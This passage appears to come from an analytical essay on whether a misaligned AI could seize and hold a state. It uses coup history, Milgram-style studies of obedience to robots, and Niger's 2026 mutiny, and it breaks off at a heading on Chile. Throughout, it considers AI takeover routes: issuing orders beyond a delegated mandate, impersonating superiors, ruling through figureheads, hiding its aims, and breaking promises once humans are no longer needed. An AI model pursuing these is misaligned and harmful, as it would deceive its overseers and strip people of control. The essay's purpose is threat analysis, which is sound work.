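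The soldiers went where they were sent but did not carry out their orders forcefully enough to succeed. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the police and military were not aggressive, and politicians of several parties, including the head of Yoon's own, got into the building. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, also attributed the quick vote partly to how passively soldiers and police carried out their task. A soldier who doubts an order can hinder it without mutinying if he walks slowly, asks for clarification, or lets someone climb a fence.

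The Constitutional Court also removed the national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful, Newsday reports. Yoon received a life sentence for rebellion, which he was appealing in July 2026. The next South Korean officer who receives such an order will know that obeying the president is a poor defence, and obeying an AI would presumably be a worse one.

### Open, disguised and delegated orders

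Officials might receive an AI's orders in three situations. An order is *open* if they know it comes from an AI acting for itself. It is *disguised* if they believe a human superior gave it. It is *delegated* if they know it comes from an AI and follow it because their institution has handed the decision to that system.

Soldiers have obeyed disguised orders before. In a famous case from October 1906, a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand captain's uniform, took command of some soldiers he met on the streets of Berlin, and led them to the town hall of Köpenick. There he had the mayor arrested and took the contents of the treasury. Voigt had no authority, but the soldiers were used to obeying captains and had no reason to check. An AI that imitated a minister's voice or sent messages from a general's account would be using a similar disguise.

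Staff already follow instructions from software when their employer has delegated decisions to it. A benefits office may follow a system's decision on a claim, and an ambulance crew may go where the dispatch software sends it. The crew is obeying the ambulance service, which has told it to follow the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational catastrophe, warns that a system may be able to do more than it is formally permitted to do. It may have technical access its owners did not authorise, and it may influence a person who holds the right to decide. An AI with a small delegated role might therefore send orders that exceed its mandate, and the staff who receive them may be unable to tell.

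### Experiments on obedience to robots

Psychologists and roboticists have tested whether people obey machines, mostly by adapting Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram had an experimenter in a lab coat tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In his best-known version, 65% of volunteers continued to the highest voltage.

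In a 2013 study, Derek Cormier, James Young and colleagues at the University of Manitoba used a boring task instead of the shocks. Young and Cormier describe the study in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes and told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to stop heard increasingly insistent prods, from a request to continue to a statement that the experiment required it. A 27-year-old actor in a lab coat gave the prods to half of the volunteers, and Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice, gave them to the rest.

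The human kept 86% of his volunteers working to the end, and the robot kept 46%. Only 27 people took part, so the exact rates mean little. Volunteers argued with the robot and proposed compromises, though the researchers had expected them to ignore it, and some carried on even though they suspected it was broken. According to the passages of the paper quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room, so it wasn't making its own decisions.

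*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to other machines. 38% of people stayed at the task when the machine was a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, 50% when it was a computer server with lights and a voice, and 46% when it was the humanoid. The team found that neither the machine's body nor whether people thought it was acting autonomously had an effect on obedience. They suggest that its perceived status as an authority may matter more. If so, an AI without a face or body could still be obeyed, but only if people saw it as an authority.

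Soldiers' obedience matters most in a coup, so a study that tested military cadets is especially relevant. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) asked people to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images and to practise until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they tried to move on, a human or robot coach urged them to keep practising. Among 60 civilians, those with the human coach continued for an average of 21.5 minutes after first asking to stop, compared with just under 10 for those with a robot. The team then repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. The cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with the human coach and between 8 and 11 with the robots, and a six-foot robot kept them practising no longer than the small ones did. Military training had apparently not taught the cadets to obey whatever was put in charge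 of them.

Other experiments found smaller gaps or none. In *Obedience to robot* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński repeated Milgram's procedure with 20 people under a professor and 20 under a robot. Science in Poland explains that such studies now stop at the tenth button, marked 150 volts, for ethical reasons. Two people in each group withdrew, and the other 90% pressed every button. With so few people and nearly all of them obeying, the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest difference. The same three researchers and a colleague later returned to the file-renaming task. SWPS University reports that 63% obeyed a robot and 75% obeyed a human, but people under the robot took 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human. This slowness may matter as much as the obedience rate, because an army that obeyed an AI at a quarter of its usual speed would resemble the soldiers outside South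 Korea's parliament.

Authority can also make a robot less persuasive. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat found that people took a robot's advice more readily when it behaved as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties.

If about half of people would obey an AI, its success could depend on how an organisation is structured. Suppose an order must pass through three people, who decide independently and obey at the rates Cormier and colleagues measured, 86% for orders from a human and 46% for orders from a robot. A human's order then gets through about 64% of the time (0.86³), and a robot's about 10% (0.46³). But if any one of the three could carry out the order alone, the robot's order succeeds about 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³). Partial obedience would therefore be a much bigger problem for an AI that needs a whole chain of command than for one that can keep asking until someone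 agrees, provided that those who refuse don't raise the alarm.

### The human behind the robot

In all of the laboratory studies, human researchers invited the participants, explained the task and introduced the robot. Participants who obeyed Nao were also obeying the University of Manitoba, and the Manitoba team notes that people may deflect the authority role from the robot to a person. The experiments therefore tested delegated orders. They provide no evidence about open ones, because no robot told participants that it had removed the researchers and was giving orders for its own purposes.

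A field experiment comes a little closer. For *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (2018), Agrawal and Williams posted a robot as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of the people who came past followed its instructions, although nobody had told them it had the authority to give any. But a guard robot in a public building looks as if somebody in charge put it there. The people who complied also saw the robot as less aggressive than the people who refused did, which suggests they complied more out of trust than intimidation.

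Milgram found that volunteers obeyed less when the authority behind an order was weaker. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reported that only about a fifth went to the end when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. When two experimenters openly disagreed about whether the volunteer should continue, none of the 20 volunteers went to the end, and nearly all stopped as soon as the disagreement began. The second result is directly relevant to disguised orders, because soldiers would face a similar conflict if the real general denied giving them.

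The experiments also differ from a takeover in their stakes. Renaming files is dull but harmless, and the volunteers could refuse without penalty. A soldier ordered to arrest a prime minister has much stronger reasons to refuse, but perhaps also more to fear from refusing, so soldiers could be either more or less obedient than the volunteers. The robots were also simple machines, and some gave unhelpful advice. Soldiers might respect an AI that had given their army good advice for years far more than the volunteers respected Nao, though that respect would have come from a role the army gave it.

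### Authority on loan

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes the status people perceive in a machine from the formal authority an organisation's procedures give it. Labels such as "assistant" or "manager" can change how people treat the same technology. Once staff build a system's recommendations into their routines, those recommendations can take on the institution's authority.

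*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that an AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that deploy the system. Unlike a government, the system cannot restore its legitimacy by apologising or promising reform. One of the paper's examples is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades, which decide university places, to British students whose exams the government had cancelled during the pandemic in 2020. In England the government gave way to public anger and dropped the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them.

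The grading algorithm was easy to abandon because it had no goals of its own, the government that had delegated grading to it was still in place, and teachers' assessments could replace it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why a much more capable system would be different. Legislatures can safely delegate to central banks and courts because they can monitor these institutions, judge their performance and take the powers back. If an AI understands its overseers far better than they understand it, they may keep the legal right to revoke its powers without being able to tell when they should. Rost is writing about a superintelligence with a lawful and limited role, but the problem would be worse if the system were also hiding its aims.

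Even a government that discovered the problem might be unable to act on it. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions which keep delegating to AI will lose the staff and skills they would need to take decisions back. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards, but the model is abstract, so these figures deserve little weight. The mechanism is more believable, since an agency that has dismissed its claims assessors cannot quickly return to human assessment. But it takes years, so it cannot by itself produce a takeover in hours, though it could make one easier.

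### Which situation resembles a coup, and how long it could last

An AI takeover would look most like the morning after a coup if the AI gave its orders openly, because everyone would know that someone new was in charge. The resemblance is otherwise weak. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a 2026 study of why people accept or reject AI authority, argues that people recognise a government's authority when its decisions appear reasoned, authored and answerable. Even a brutal colonel is identifiable as the author of his decisions, and people can blame him, bargain with him and perhaps one day put him on trial. Officials would know that the orders came from the AI, but few would see it as holding any office. Since its identity would already be known, obedience would not depend on concealment. It would last for as long as the AI could pay or frighten people, and might never begin.

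People can be very obedient to an AI that disguises its orders as a superior's, but this is closer to fraud than to a coup, because coup leaders announce themselves so that people will go on obeying them under their own names. The deception would probably fail within hours or days of a credible denial from the person the AI had impersonated. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites an experiment in which a bot lost much of its ability to win people's cooperation once they learned it was a bot, although it behaved as cooperatively as before. The AI would have longer if the real superior were dead, cut off or on its side, or if staff could no longer tell a true denial from a fake one. In that last case, though, staff might stop trusting any electronic orders, including the AI's.

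Orders given under delegated authority come closest to the way coups secure obedience. Plotters' own troops obey them because the army put the plotters in command, and the rest of the state keeps working because its orders still come through the usual offices. An AI with a delegated role would have the same kind of borrowed authority. After discovery, it could lose that authority in a day if someone had the undisputed right to revoke it, could reach the staff and had people ready to take over the work. If any of these conditions was missing, staff might keep obeying for weeks or months, less from loyalty than because essential work, such as dispatching ambulances, still had to be done.

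The kind of orders the AI would need to give limits this route. Delegation secures obedience for the routine decisions an institution meant to hand over, which mostly fall within Barnard's zone of indifference, the range of orders people follow without questioning the authority behind them. Seizing a state takes unusual orders, such as closing a parliament or arresting ministers, and these make people ask who is giving the order and by what right. South Korean soldiers hesitated over such orders from their own elected president. An AI in charge of the soldiers' rosters and fuel would have had less standing to give those orders, although it might have found it easier to keep the soldiers away.

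## Legitimacy, recognition and holding power afterwards

After a coup, the new rulers have to consolidate their power, and many fail. Soldiers may help with a coup without agreeing to serve the new rulers for years afterwards. Archigos, a database of the world's political leaders, lists 308 who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015, of whom 158 also lost it irregularly. Of the 1,472 who came to power regularly, only 213 lost it irregularly. An AI that had seized a state would also have to consolidate its power, unless it could do without the people whom human rulers have to win over.

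### What new rulers do, and why

Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, point out that coup leaders have to justify how they came to power as well as why they should rule. *Coups and framing* (Yukawa, Hidaka and Kushima, 2020) examined what militaries said after every successful coup from 1975 to 2014. It found that after the Cold War, officers began to deny that they had carried out a coup or set up a military government, and to call their actions democratic. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Coups, Justification, and Democracy* (2019), found that the appeal to democracy faded in the late 2000s and linked this to weaker foreign opposition to coups. The officers were evidently speaking to foreign governments as well as to their own citizens.

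Many coup leaders promise that their rule will be short, which gives opponents a reason to wait instead of fighting. According to *Our rule is only temporary* (Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues, 2023), such promises have reduced both protests and foreign condemnation, but only since the end of the Cold War. Civilian ministers make the promise look more serious and, unlike most colonels, they know how to run a budget.

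Other measures target the people with weapons. After Thailand's 2006 coup, the defence budget rose by about a third in a year, which gave the army a stake in the new order. An amnesty protects the plotters and their helpers from later trials. Chile's military government issued one in 1978 that covered most crimes since its coup. Purges remove officers who could carry out the next coup. Sudduth finds in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily too weak to overthrow them, because a purge is safest then. This means a new ruler's helpers are in most danger once he feels secure.

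### Elections after coups

More than half of the leaders who take power in military coups hold elections to legitimate their regimes, according to *Who votes after a coup?* (2023). Grewal and Kureshi, who studied military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, argue that leaders who overthrow an elected government are less likely to hold elections than other coup leaders, unless they have ties to US military aid. A plausible reason is that the people they overthrew might win again.

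Voters do not always accept the result of a coup. In Egypt, the army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013 and held a presidential election the following year. *Who votes after a coup?* compares districts before and after the coup and finds that those that had supported Morsi more strongly had lower turnout and more spoilt ballots.

In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), Goemans and Marinov studied 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. Competitive elections followed within five years in 25% of cases before 1991 and 74% after that. These were often real elections, since the coup leader was out of power afterwards in more than three-quarters of cases in both periods. Goemans and Marinov attribute the change to Western donors, who began to demand elections once they no longer needed allies against the Soviet Union. The published version, *Coups and Democracy* (2014), reports that the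 countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after coups.

In their model, a coup leader chooses between trying to stay in power and holding elections. Staying is worth 1 to him if he succeeds and 0 if someone throws him out, and β is his chance of succeeding. Elections are worth t, the value to him of whatever policies the voters choose. He tries to stay if β is greater than t, for example if β is 0.6 and t is 0.4. If donors then cut off his aid and β falls to 0.3, he does better to hold elections. The expected value of a successful coup also falls, from 0.6 to 0.4, so fewer officers will think a coup worth attempting.

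Elections have recently become a way for coup leaders to stay in power. In *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa*, Asiedu describes how courts in both countries certified elections that turned military rulers into constitutional presidents. The figures up to 2004 may therefore be too optimistic for the present.

### How long they last

Some coup leaders are much less likely than others to be overthrown. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, followed 773 leaders who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. Of these, 95 came in through coups that only changed the person at the top, and 108 through coups that replaced the whole regime. The second group, together with leaders of successful rebellions and protests, were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than leaders who rose in a reshuffle or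 a crisis appointment. Sudduth and Bell argue that overthrowing an entire regime proves the strength of the new leader's supporters, which deters rivals. Alternatively, these leaders may be safer because they are stronger, whether or not rivals infer that from the takeover.

The protection does not extend to assassination, foreign invasion or betrayal by the leader's own allies, and it fades as old supporters drift away. Sudduth and Bell's estimates imply that the odds of removal by outsiders in the first year are about 13 times as high for a leader who came in through a reshuffle as for one who overthrew a regime. By the fifth year, the ratio falls to about 4.

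*Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) found that foreign reactions strongly influence how long leaders stay in power after a coup, especially when those reactions come from powerful states and organisations. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because foreign governments may also be quicker to condemn a junta that looks likely to fall.

### What recognition brings

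When other governments recognise a new ruler, they treat him as speaking for the state. This affects his access to money, because a state keeps part of its reserves in foreign banks, and those banks have to decide whose signature to accept. Days after the coup in Myanmar in February 2021, the generals tried to withdraw about $1 billion of the country's reserves from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and American officials blocked the transfer. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) refused to let the new government use about $160 million of the country's reserves there. Recognition also determines who can sign treaties and loan agreements for the country, who sits in its seat at the United Nations, and who can buy arms legally from governments that require an official buyer.

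Coup leaders know that holding power can depend on foreign recognition. Goemans and Marinov mention that Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who seized the Central African Republic, promised in his first announcement to respect all foreign agreements, although he was also abolishing the bourgeoisie. In Guatemala in 1931, General Manuel Orellana resigned after the United States withheld recognition.

The African Union suspends members after unconstitutional seizures of power. A suspended government loses its seat and some standing, but little money. Aid cuts hurt more. The European Union suspended aid after seven coups in the 1990s, and American law bars most direct aid to a government after a military coup. In an article republished by allAfrica (2026), the economist John Mukum Mbaku cites IMF estimates that coups reduce economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and that coups in Africa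 reduce investment by 14.3%. These figures cover all the disruption a coup causes, so sanctions account for only part of them.

Pressure can also backfire. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, found that coup leaders move towards elections when foreign democracies support them and towards authoritarian rule when others condemn them. This fits Goemans and Marinov's findings if pressure works through aid that a junta can still win back. A ruler who expects hostility whatever he does gains nothing abroad by calling an election. In *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations guide for American officials, Cecily Brewer recommends isolating coup leaders while the coup might still be reversed, and bargaining with them once they have consolidated power. She also thinks the old American methods work less well now that juntas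 can turn to Russia or China.

### Niger, 2023 to 2026

Niger has had both kinds of junta. Major Daouda Malam Wanké, the head of the presidential guard, took power in April 1999, when foreign aid paid for about 80% of the government's operating budget. Goemans and Marinov recount that he assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked for money. He held the elections that year and left office.

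On 26 July 2023 another head of the presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The army command endorsed the coup the next day and said it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between units, which is how Singh would expect officers to reason. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that Tchiani blamed Bazoum for corruption and for failing to contain jihadist groups, and said he was saving the country from a "gradual and inevitable demise". Tchiani appointed a civilian economist as prime minister and promised a transition of no more than three years.

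The foreign response was unusually severe. The West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, closed its members' borders with Niger, froze the country's assets in the regional central bank and threatened to invade. Nigeria cut off the electricity it supplied, which had met about 70% of Niger's demand. The African Union suspended Niger in August. The junta cut the year's budget by 40% and missed more than $500 million in debt payments. But ECOWAS never invaded, and in February 2024 it lifted most of its sanctions. By then Tchiani had expelled the French troops and was turning to Russia.

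He also broke his promises. In 2025 he became transitional president, which extended military rule to at least 2030, and dissolved the political parties. Security got worse, and Ben Hammou puts civilian and military casualties in 2025 at close to 2,000. At the remote garrison of Termit, soldiers mutinied over supplies and living conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

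Around midnight on 28 August 2026, shooting began at the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026), young soldiers, mostly from units fighting the jihadists, took colleagues hostage at an air base there and fought the presidential guard for hours. The defence ministry called it a "spontaneous outburst". Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher interviewed in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), thinks it was a coup attempt because the soldiers also attacked the presidential palace and the national television station, as coup plotters have done for decades. The presidential guard held the palace. Nobody knew which side the unit at the television station would take, and Guichaoua says many people were waiting to see what happened.

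Russia's Africa Corps, a force under the Russian defence ministry, ended the standoff. It had only 200 to 300 people in Niger, with its headquarters at the same airport. A diplomat quoted in allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) said the presidential guard retook the base "with the help of the Russians". Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) thought the fight could have gone either way until the Russians joined in.

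A few hundred Russians could not have beaten Niger's whole army, but most of the army stayed out of the fight. The Russians could decide the outcome because they took orders from Moscow and did not have to guess which side other soldiers would join. In a coup, a small force that will fight regardless of what others expect matters far more than its size suggests.

This protection made Tchiani dependent on Moscow. If Moscow came to prefer another general, the troops who saved him might stand aside. The Russians also do not remove the grievances behind the mutiny. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, told the Associated Press that the Africa Corps prioritizes keeping the juntas in power over fighting jihadists. Foreign protection has not always worked. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied the dictatorships that great powers sponsored between 1946 and 2010.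 Western sponsorship was not associated with survival, while Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse, which Casey attributes to the coup-prevention methods that Moscow imposed on its clients' armies.

Niger's government also relied on more than force. When the Russians defended it, it already had a loyal guard, working ministries and a great power willing to deal with it. Tchiani could survive without the approval of ECOWAS or of many of his own soldiers, but he still needed a working administration to collect taxes, which 300 Russians could not have done for him.

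### What an AI would need

An AI that ruled openly would need to justify its rule for as long as it relied on people who wanted a justification. It could cite an emergency, as juntas do. But it would struggle to use their favourite claim, that they are only looking after the state until civilians can take over, because most listeners would wonder what reason it would ever have to leave.

An AI that seized power could not stand for election under any existing constitution. It could allow an election among human candidates and try to control the winner, but it would then be ruling through a figurehead, and the vote would give legitimacy to the figurehead rather than to the AI. Civilian partners would matter less for their skills, which a capable AI might already have, than for their ability to represent the government in public and their legal power to sign documents.

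An AI that controlled the treasury could easily pay the army, as long as people still trusted the currency. Purges are harder to assess. If many copies of the AI ran the government and shared its goals, it might have fewer rivals among its closest allies than any dictator. But its human helpers could still turn on it, and Sudduth's finding would give them more reason to fear being discarded.

No government has a procedure for recognising software as the government of another country. Lack of recognition might not matter to an AI that needed no loans, but it would probably need imported chips and spare parts for some time, and other countries could refuse to sell them. ECOWAS could tolerate Tchiani because he threatened no government but Niger's. An AI that had taken one state might take others, so other governments would have a much stronger reason to act together against it, possibly with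 measures harsher than sanctions. An AI that controlled a nuclear power could deter them, though.

### Could anyone believe its promises?

Most of these measures depend on promises. The army has to believe that its pay will continue, the helpers that the amnesty will hold, and the opposition that the election will happen. Human rulers often break such promises, as Tchiani did, but people still have some reason to believe them, because a ruler who cheats his officers or donors will need officers and loans again.

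An AI would have the same reason to keep its word only while it expected to go on needing people. Suppose that people's cooperation is worth 1 to the AI each year, and that breaking its promises would gain it 3 at once but end the cooperation for good. Let q be the chance, each year, that it will still need people the year after. Future cooperation is then worth q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q). This is more than 3, so the AI does better to keep its promises, only if q is above 0.75. For example, future cooperation is worth 9 if q is 0.9, but only 1 if q is 0.5.

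A human ruler's q stays close to 1, because every government so far has needed soldiers and taxpayers. An AI's q would fall as machines took over people's work. People could not observe q directly, and the AI would have a strong reason to hide how close it was to no longer needing them. Anyone who expected it to break its promises next year would have less reason to help it this year.

An AI might be able to reassure people in ways that no general can. It could let outsiders inspect its code and internal workings. But if people could reliably read its goals this way, they would probably have discovered that it was misaligned before it took over. It could also give people benefits in advance, or leave them in control of something it needed, such as its electricity supply. This would be more convincing than words alone, but it would also give people a means of removing the AI. Some misaligned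 systems might value keeping their word, but one that had hidden its aims for years would have trouble convincing anyone of that.

Promises to the AI would be equally hard to believe. Juntas sometimes give up power in return for an amnesty. In Goemans and Marinov's model, a general decides whether to do so by comparing his chance of holding on with what he would get under elected rulers, which may be a pension and a quiet life. For a misaligned AI, elected rule would probably mean that people shut it down or retrained it. If t is close to 0, the AI will try to keep power even when β is very small. Sanctions could still weaken it but not persuade it to give up power.

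### A figurehead, hiding or force

If an AI cannot hold office, it could leave a human in office. A president or general who spoke for it could be recognised by other states, sign treaties and win elections. Foreign powers have often installed such figures. But a recognised president has powers of his own. He could denounce the AI on television, and the banks, courts and embassies that accepted his signature would have to take him seriously. He might also look weak. If he had risen through an obscure appointment, Sudduth and Bell's findings suggest that other officers would be tempted to overthrow him, since they would not know what was backing him.

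An AI could also hide from everyone, including the politicians it influenced. The lawful government would still appear to rule, so there would be no usurper for anyone to reject. However, the AI could get only decisions that the government might plausibly make, because a radical change of policy would attract attention. The next election could also remove the politicians it had learned to influence. Such hidden influence could last for years, but it is not much like a coup and falls well short of disempowering humanity.

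The remaining option is to use force without seeking anyone's approval. Armed machines would not wait to see which side the army took, and in this most important respect they would resemble the Russians in Niamey. Unlike the Russians, they might have no distant government that could recall them. But an AI would also have to run the country after the fighting, and skilled workers can deliberately do their jobs badly without making it obvious, so force is a poor way to get good work from them.

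### When legitimacy stops mattering

A defender of the takeover argument can reply that all of this concerns a temporary problem. Rulers offer justifications, elections, amnesties and salaries to get other people's cooperation, and a ruler who no longer needed that cooperation could stop offering them. Human rulers always need it, which may be the only reason that every ruler seems to need legitimacy. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories might not need human cooperation.

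This conditional claim is hard to fault, so the remaining dispute is about how long the AI would need people after the seizure. Suppose a ruler whom most people reject has a 30% chance of losing power in any given year. The ruler then has a 34% chance of keeping power for three years, but a 91% chance of keeping it for three months. If an AI could stop needing people within months, its lack of legitimacy might hardly matter. If it needed them for a decade, its chance of keeping power that long would be under 3%, unless it became accepted or stayed hidden.

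The calculation assumes a constant risk, which probably understates the AI's risk early on, because rejected rulers are often weakest at the start; Kapp fell in four days. The reply also considers only people's refusal to cooperate. Even if an AI needed nothing from people, they could still sabotage its machines, and they would be more willing to try if they regarded it as a usurper. The AI could respond with surveillance and violence, but it would need enough machines to do that as well as everything else.

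## How foreign governments have staged coups through local allies

Some foreign governments have brought down another country's leader within days by working through his own officers, even though they had no more right to rule that country than an AI would have. The United States did this in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and tried and failed in Chile in 1970. These are the closest human cases to a coup by an actor whom nobody in the country would accept as ruler.

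### How sponsorship works

A sponsor is an outside power that wants a government removed, and its proxies are the local people who act for it. The sponsor cannot command the target country's army, so it looks for officers and politicians who have rank and already want the leader gone. Their grievances may concern promotions, the army's budget or the direction of the country. The sponsor gives them what they lack and hides its own part so that the coup looks domestic.

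A foreign government can pay for newspapers, crowds and the goodwill of undecided people. Its agents can also gather information that helps plotters find one another, by separately sounding out officers who are afraid to ask each other.

A foreign sponsor's assurances can make officers more willing to join a coup by changing what they expect to happen to them if it fails. In the coordination game between soldiers, a soldier who loses 4 by backing the losing side, and who values loyalty to the government at 1, joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of success. If a sponsor promises him a safe life abroad, so that he loses only 1 by joining a failed coup, he joins if he thinks the chance is above 43%.

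### Iran, August 1953

Mohammad Mosaddeq became prime minister of Iran in 1951 and nationalised the British-controlled oil company. Britain imposed an embargo and looked for ways to remove him. The United States joined the effort after President Eisenhower took office in 1953, because his officials feared that the communist Tudeh Party would benefit from the turmoil.

In 1962 the CIA destroyed most of its files on the 1953 coup in Iran, so historians depend heavily on the agency's internal histories. Donald Wilber, who helped plan the coup, wrote one in 1954, which the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski analyses in MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000). Koch, a CIA staff historian, wrote another, *Zendebad, Shah!* ("Long live the Shah!"), in 1998.

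The CIA and British intelligence chose a retired general, Fazlollah Zahedi, to replace Mosaddeq. Koch describes him as the only opposition figure with both a consistent record against Mosaddeq and a significant following. According to MERIP, Wilber's history describes him less favourably, as a man with almost no organisation who knew none of the young officers recruited for the coup. The CIA gave its Tehran station $1 million to bring Mosaddeq down, and at least $60,000 of it went to Zahedi to win friends.

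Money could not give the plotters command of the army. American military attachés reported that more than 99% of Iranian officers would obey the Shah, the country's monarch, if he gave the order. But he had stayed silent, and Mosaddeq's chief of staff was giving the orders. Officers took the Shah's silence as consent to those orders and regarded disobedience as close to treason. The American ambassador warned during early planning that the army would not take part without the Shah's active cooperation, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The CIA pressed the Shah for almost three weeks before he signed decrees dismissing Mosaddeq and appointing Zahedi.

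The first attempt failed because someone betrayed it. Shortly before midnight on 15 August, the commander of the Imperial Guard set out with two truckloads of soldiers to deliver the decrees and arrest Mosaddeq, but troops loyal to Mosaddeq arrested him instead. A general who was supposed to capture the army's headquarters saw soldiers around the building and turned back. Most of the other Iranian plotters went into hiding, and the Shah fled the country.

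Officials in Washington were ready to give up, but Kermit Roosevelt, who was running the operation in Tehran, kept going. His team hid Zahedi, who would become prime minister, in a CIA safe house during the coup and publicised the decrees, which made Mosaddeq look like he was defying the constitution. On 19 August a crowd led by weightlifters and acrobats, and stirred up by clerics, marched through the capital. Koch writes that the Iranian army had a long tradition of waiting to see who controlled the streets. By 11:30 that morning truckloads of soldiers were joining the crowd. In the afternoon the royalists held the radio station, where one of the first speakers, a woman, urged Iranians to prove that foreigners could not capture their country.

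### What the CIA added

Historians still argue about how much of this the CIA caused. *The Iran Coup That Never Dies* (2021) argues that America's role was minor and that Iranian generals, clerics and ordinary citizens ended Mosaddeq's premiership. Ray Takeyh, an Iran analyst, had made a similar case in 2014, and the National Security Archive places him in a series of respected scholars who hold Iranians fundamentally responsible. The evidence for this view includes Mosaddeq's purge of the officer corps and his cuts to the army's budget, which gave officers their own reasons to act. Koch, who gives the CIA a good deal of credit, accepts that the size of the crowds on 19 August surprised Roosevelt. People also celebrated the Shah's return in distant cities where the agency lacked both the money and the agents to organise anything.

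Scholars nevertheless generally agree that Washington and London intervened significantly and that Mosaddegh, whom they helped to overthrow, was popular, according to *Communism, Cold War, and the 1953 Coup* (Azizi, 2024). The historian Ervand Abrahamian goes further, concluding in a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2021) that the coup would not have happened without the Americans' active participation.

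The best evidence for the CIA's importance is that the Iranian plotters gave up after the first attempt failed, even though they had the Shah's decrees and the commander of his guard. Koch worked for the CIA and may have overrated its officers, but nobody disputes the arrests or the Shah's flight. It is harder to establish how far the agency organised the crowds. MERIP mentions an eyewitness's claim that so much American money went into the crowds that the price of a dollar fell from 128 rials to less than 80. The fall could have had other causes, such as traders' hopes for an end to the oil dispute.

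The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. The officers' loyalty to the Shah, the legal force of his decrees and much of the crowd's anger were Iranian, and $1 million could not have bought them. The CIA did badly when it tried to rely on people it had paid or cultivated. It had bribed members of parliament to vote Mosaddeq out, but he closed the parliament, and the clerics it was counting on to create a political crisis would not commit. The agency's contribution was to press the hesitant Shah, shelter his candidate and try again after the Iranians had stopped. Without this, Mosaddeq might still have fallen later, but probably not that week.

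### Guatemala, June 1954

President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala had taken land from large estates, including those of the American-owned United Fruit Company, and had communists among his advisers. The CIA's proxy was an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, who had fewer than 500 men. They invaded on 18 June 1954, while a few aircraft attacked towns and a CIA radio station broadcast reports of a large rebel army. Within three days, two of the colonel's four bands had turned back. At the town of Gualán, about 30 soldiers defeated a band of 122.

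Arbenz still resigned on 27 June. In *Secret History, Second Edition*, an expanded edition of his internal history for the CIA, the historian Nick Cullather (2006) argues that Arbenz resigned because the army deserted him. Guatemalan officers could have crushed the invaders but feared that the United States would then send its own troops. The commanders at the front refused to fight and told Arbenz to go. The extract reproduced by the College of Wooster also describes a legend within the agency that Arbenz "lost his nerve" because of the radio propaganda and air raids.

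Many officers also disliked the communists around Arbenz and his wish to arm civilians. But they had put up with him for three years, and there is little sign that they would have removed him that June without the American threat. Castillo Armas looked likely to win only because the United States backed him. The foreign sponsor therefore contributed more in Guatemala than in Iran.

The officers first replaced Arbenz with Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, who was not the CIA's choice. Díaz announced that he would keep fighting Castillo Armas. The United States pressured him out of office within two days, and Castillo Armas was head of the government by early July. A member of Castillo Armas's palace guard shot him dead in 1957.

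Koch thinks the two quick successes misled the CIA into believing it could change governments in poor countries at will and at little cost. Roosevelt had warned Eisenhower's cabinet against that conclusion, telling them the operation in Iran had worked because the army and the people supported it.

### Chile, October 1970

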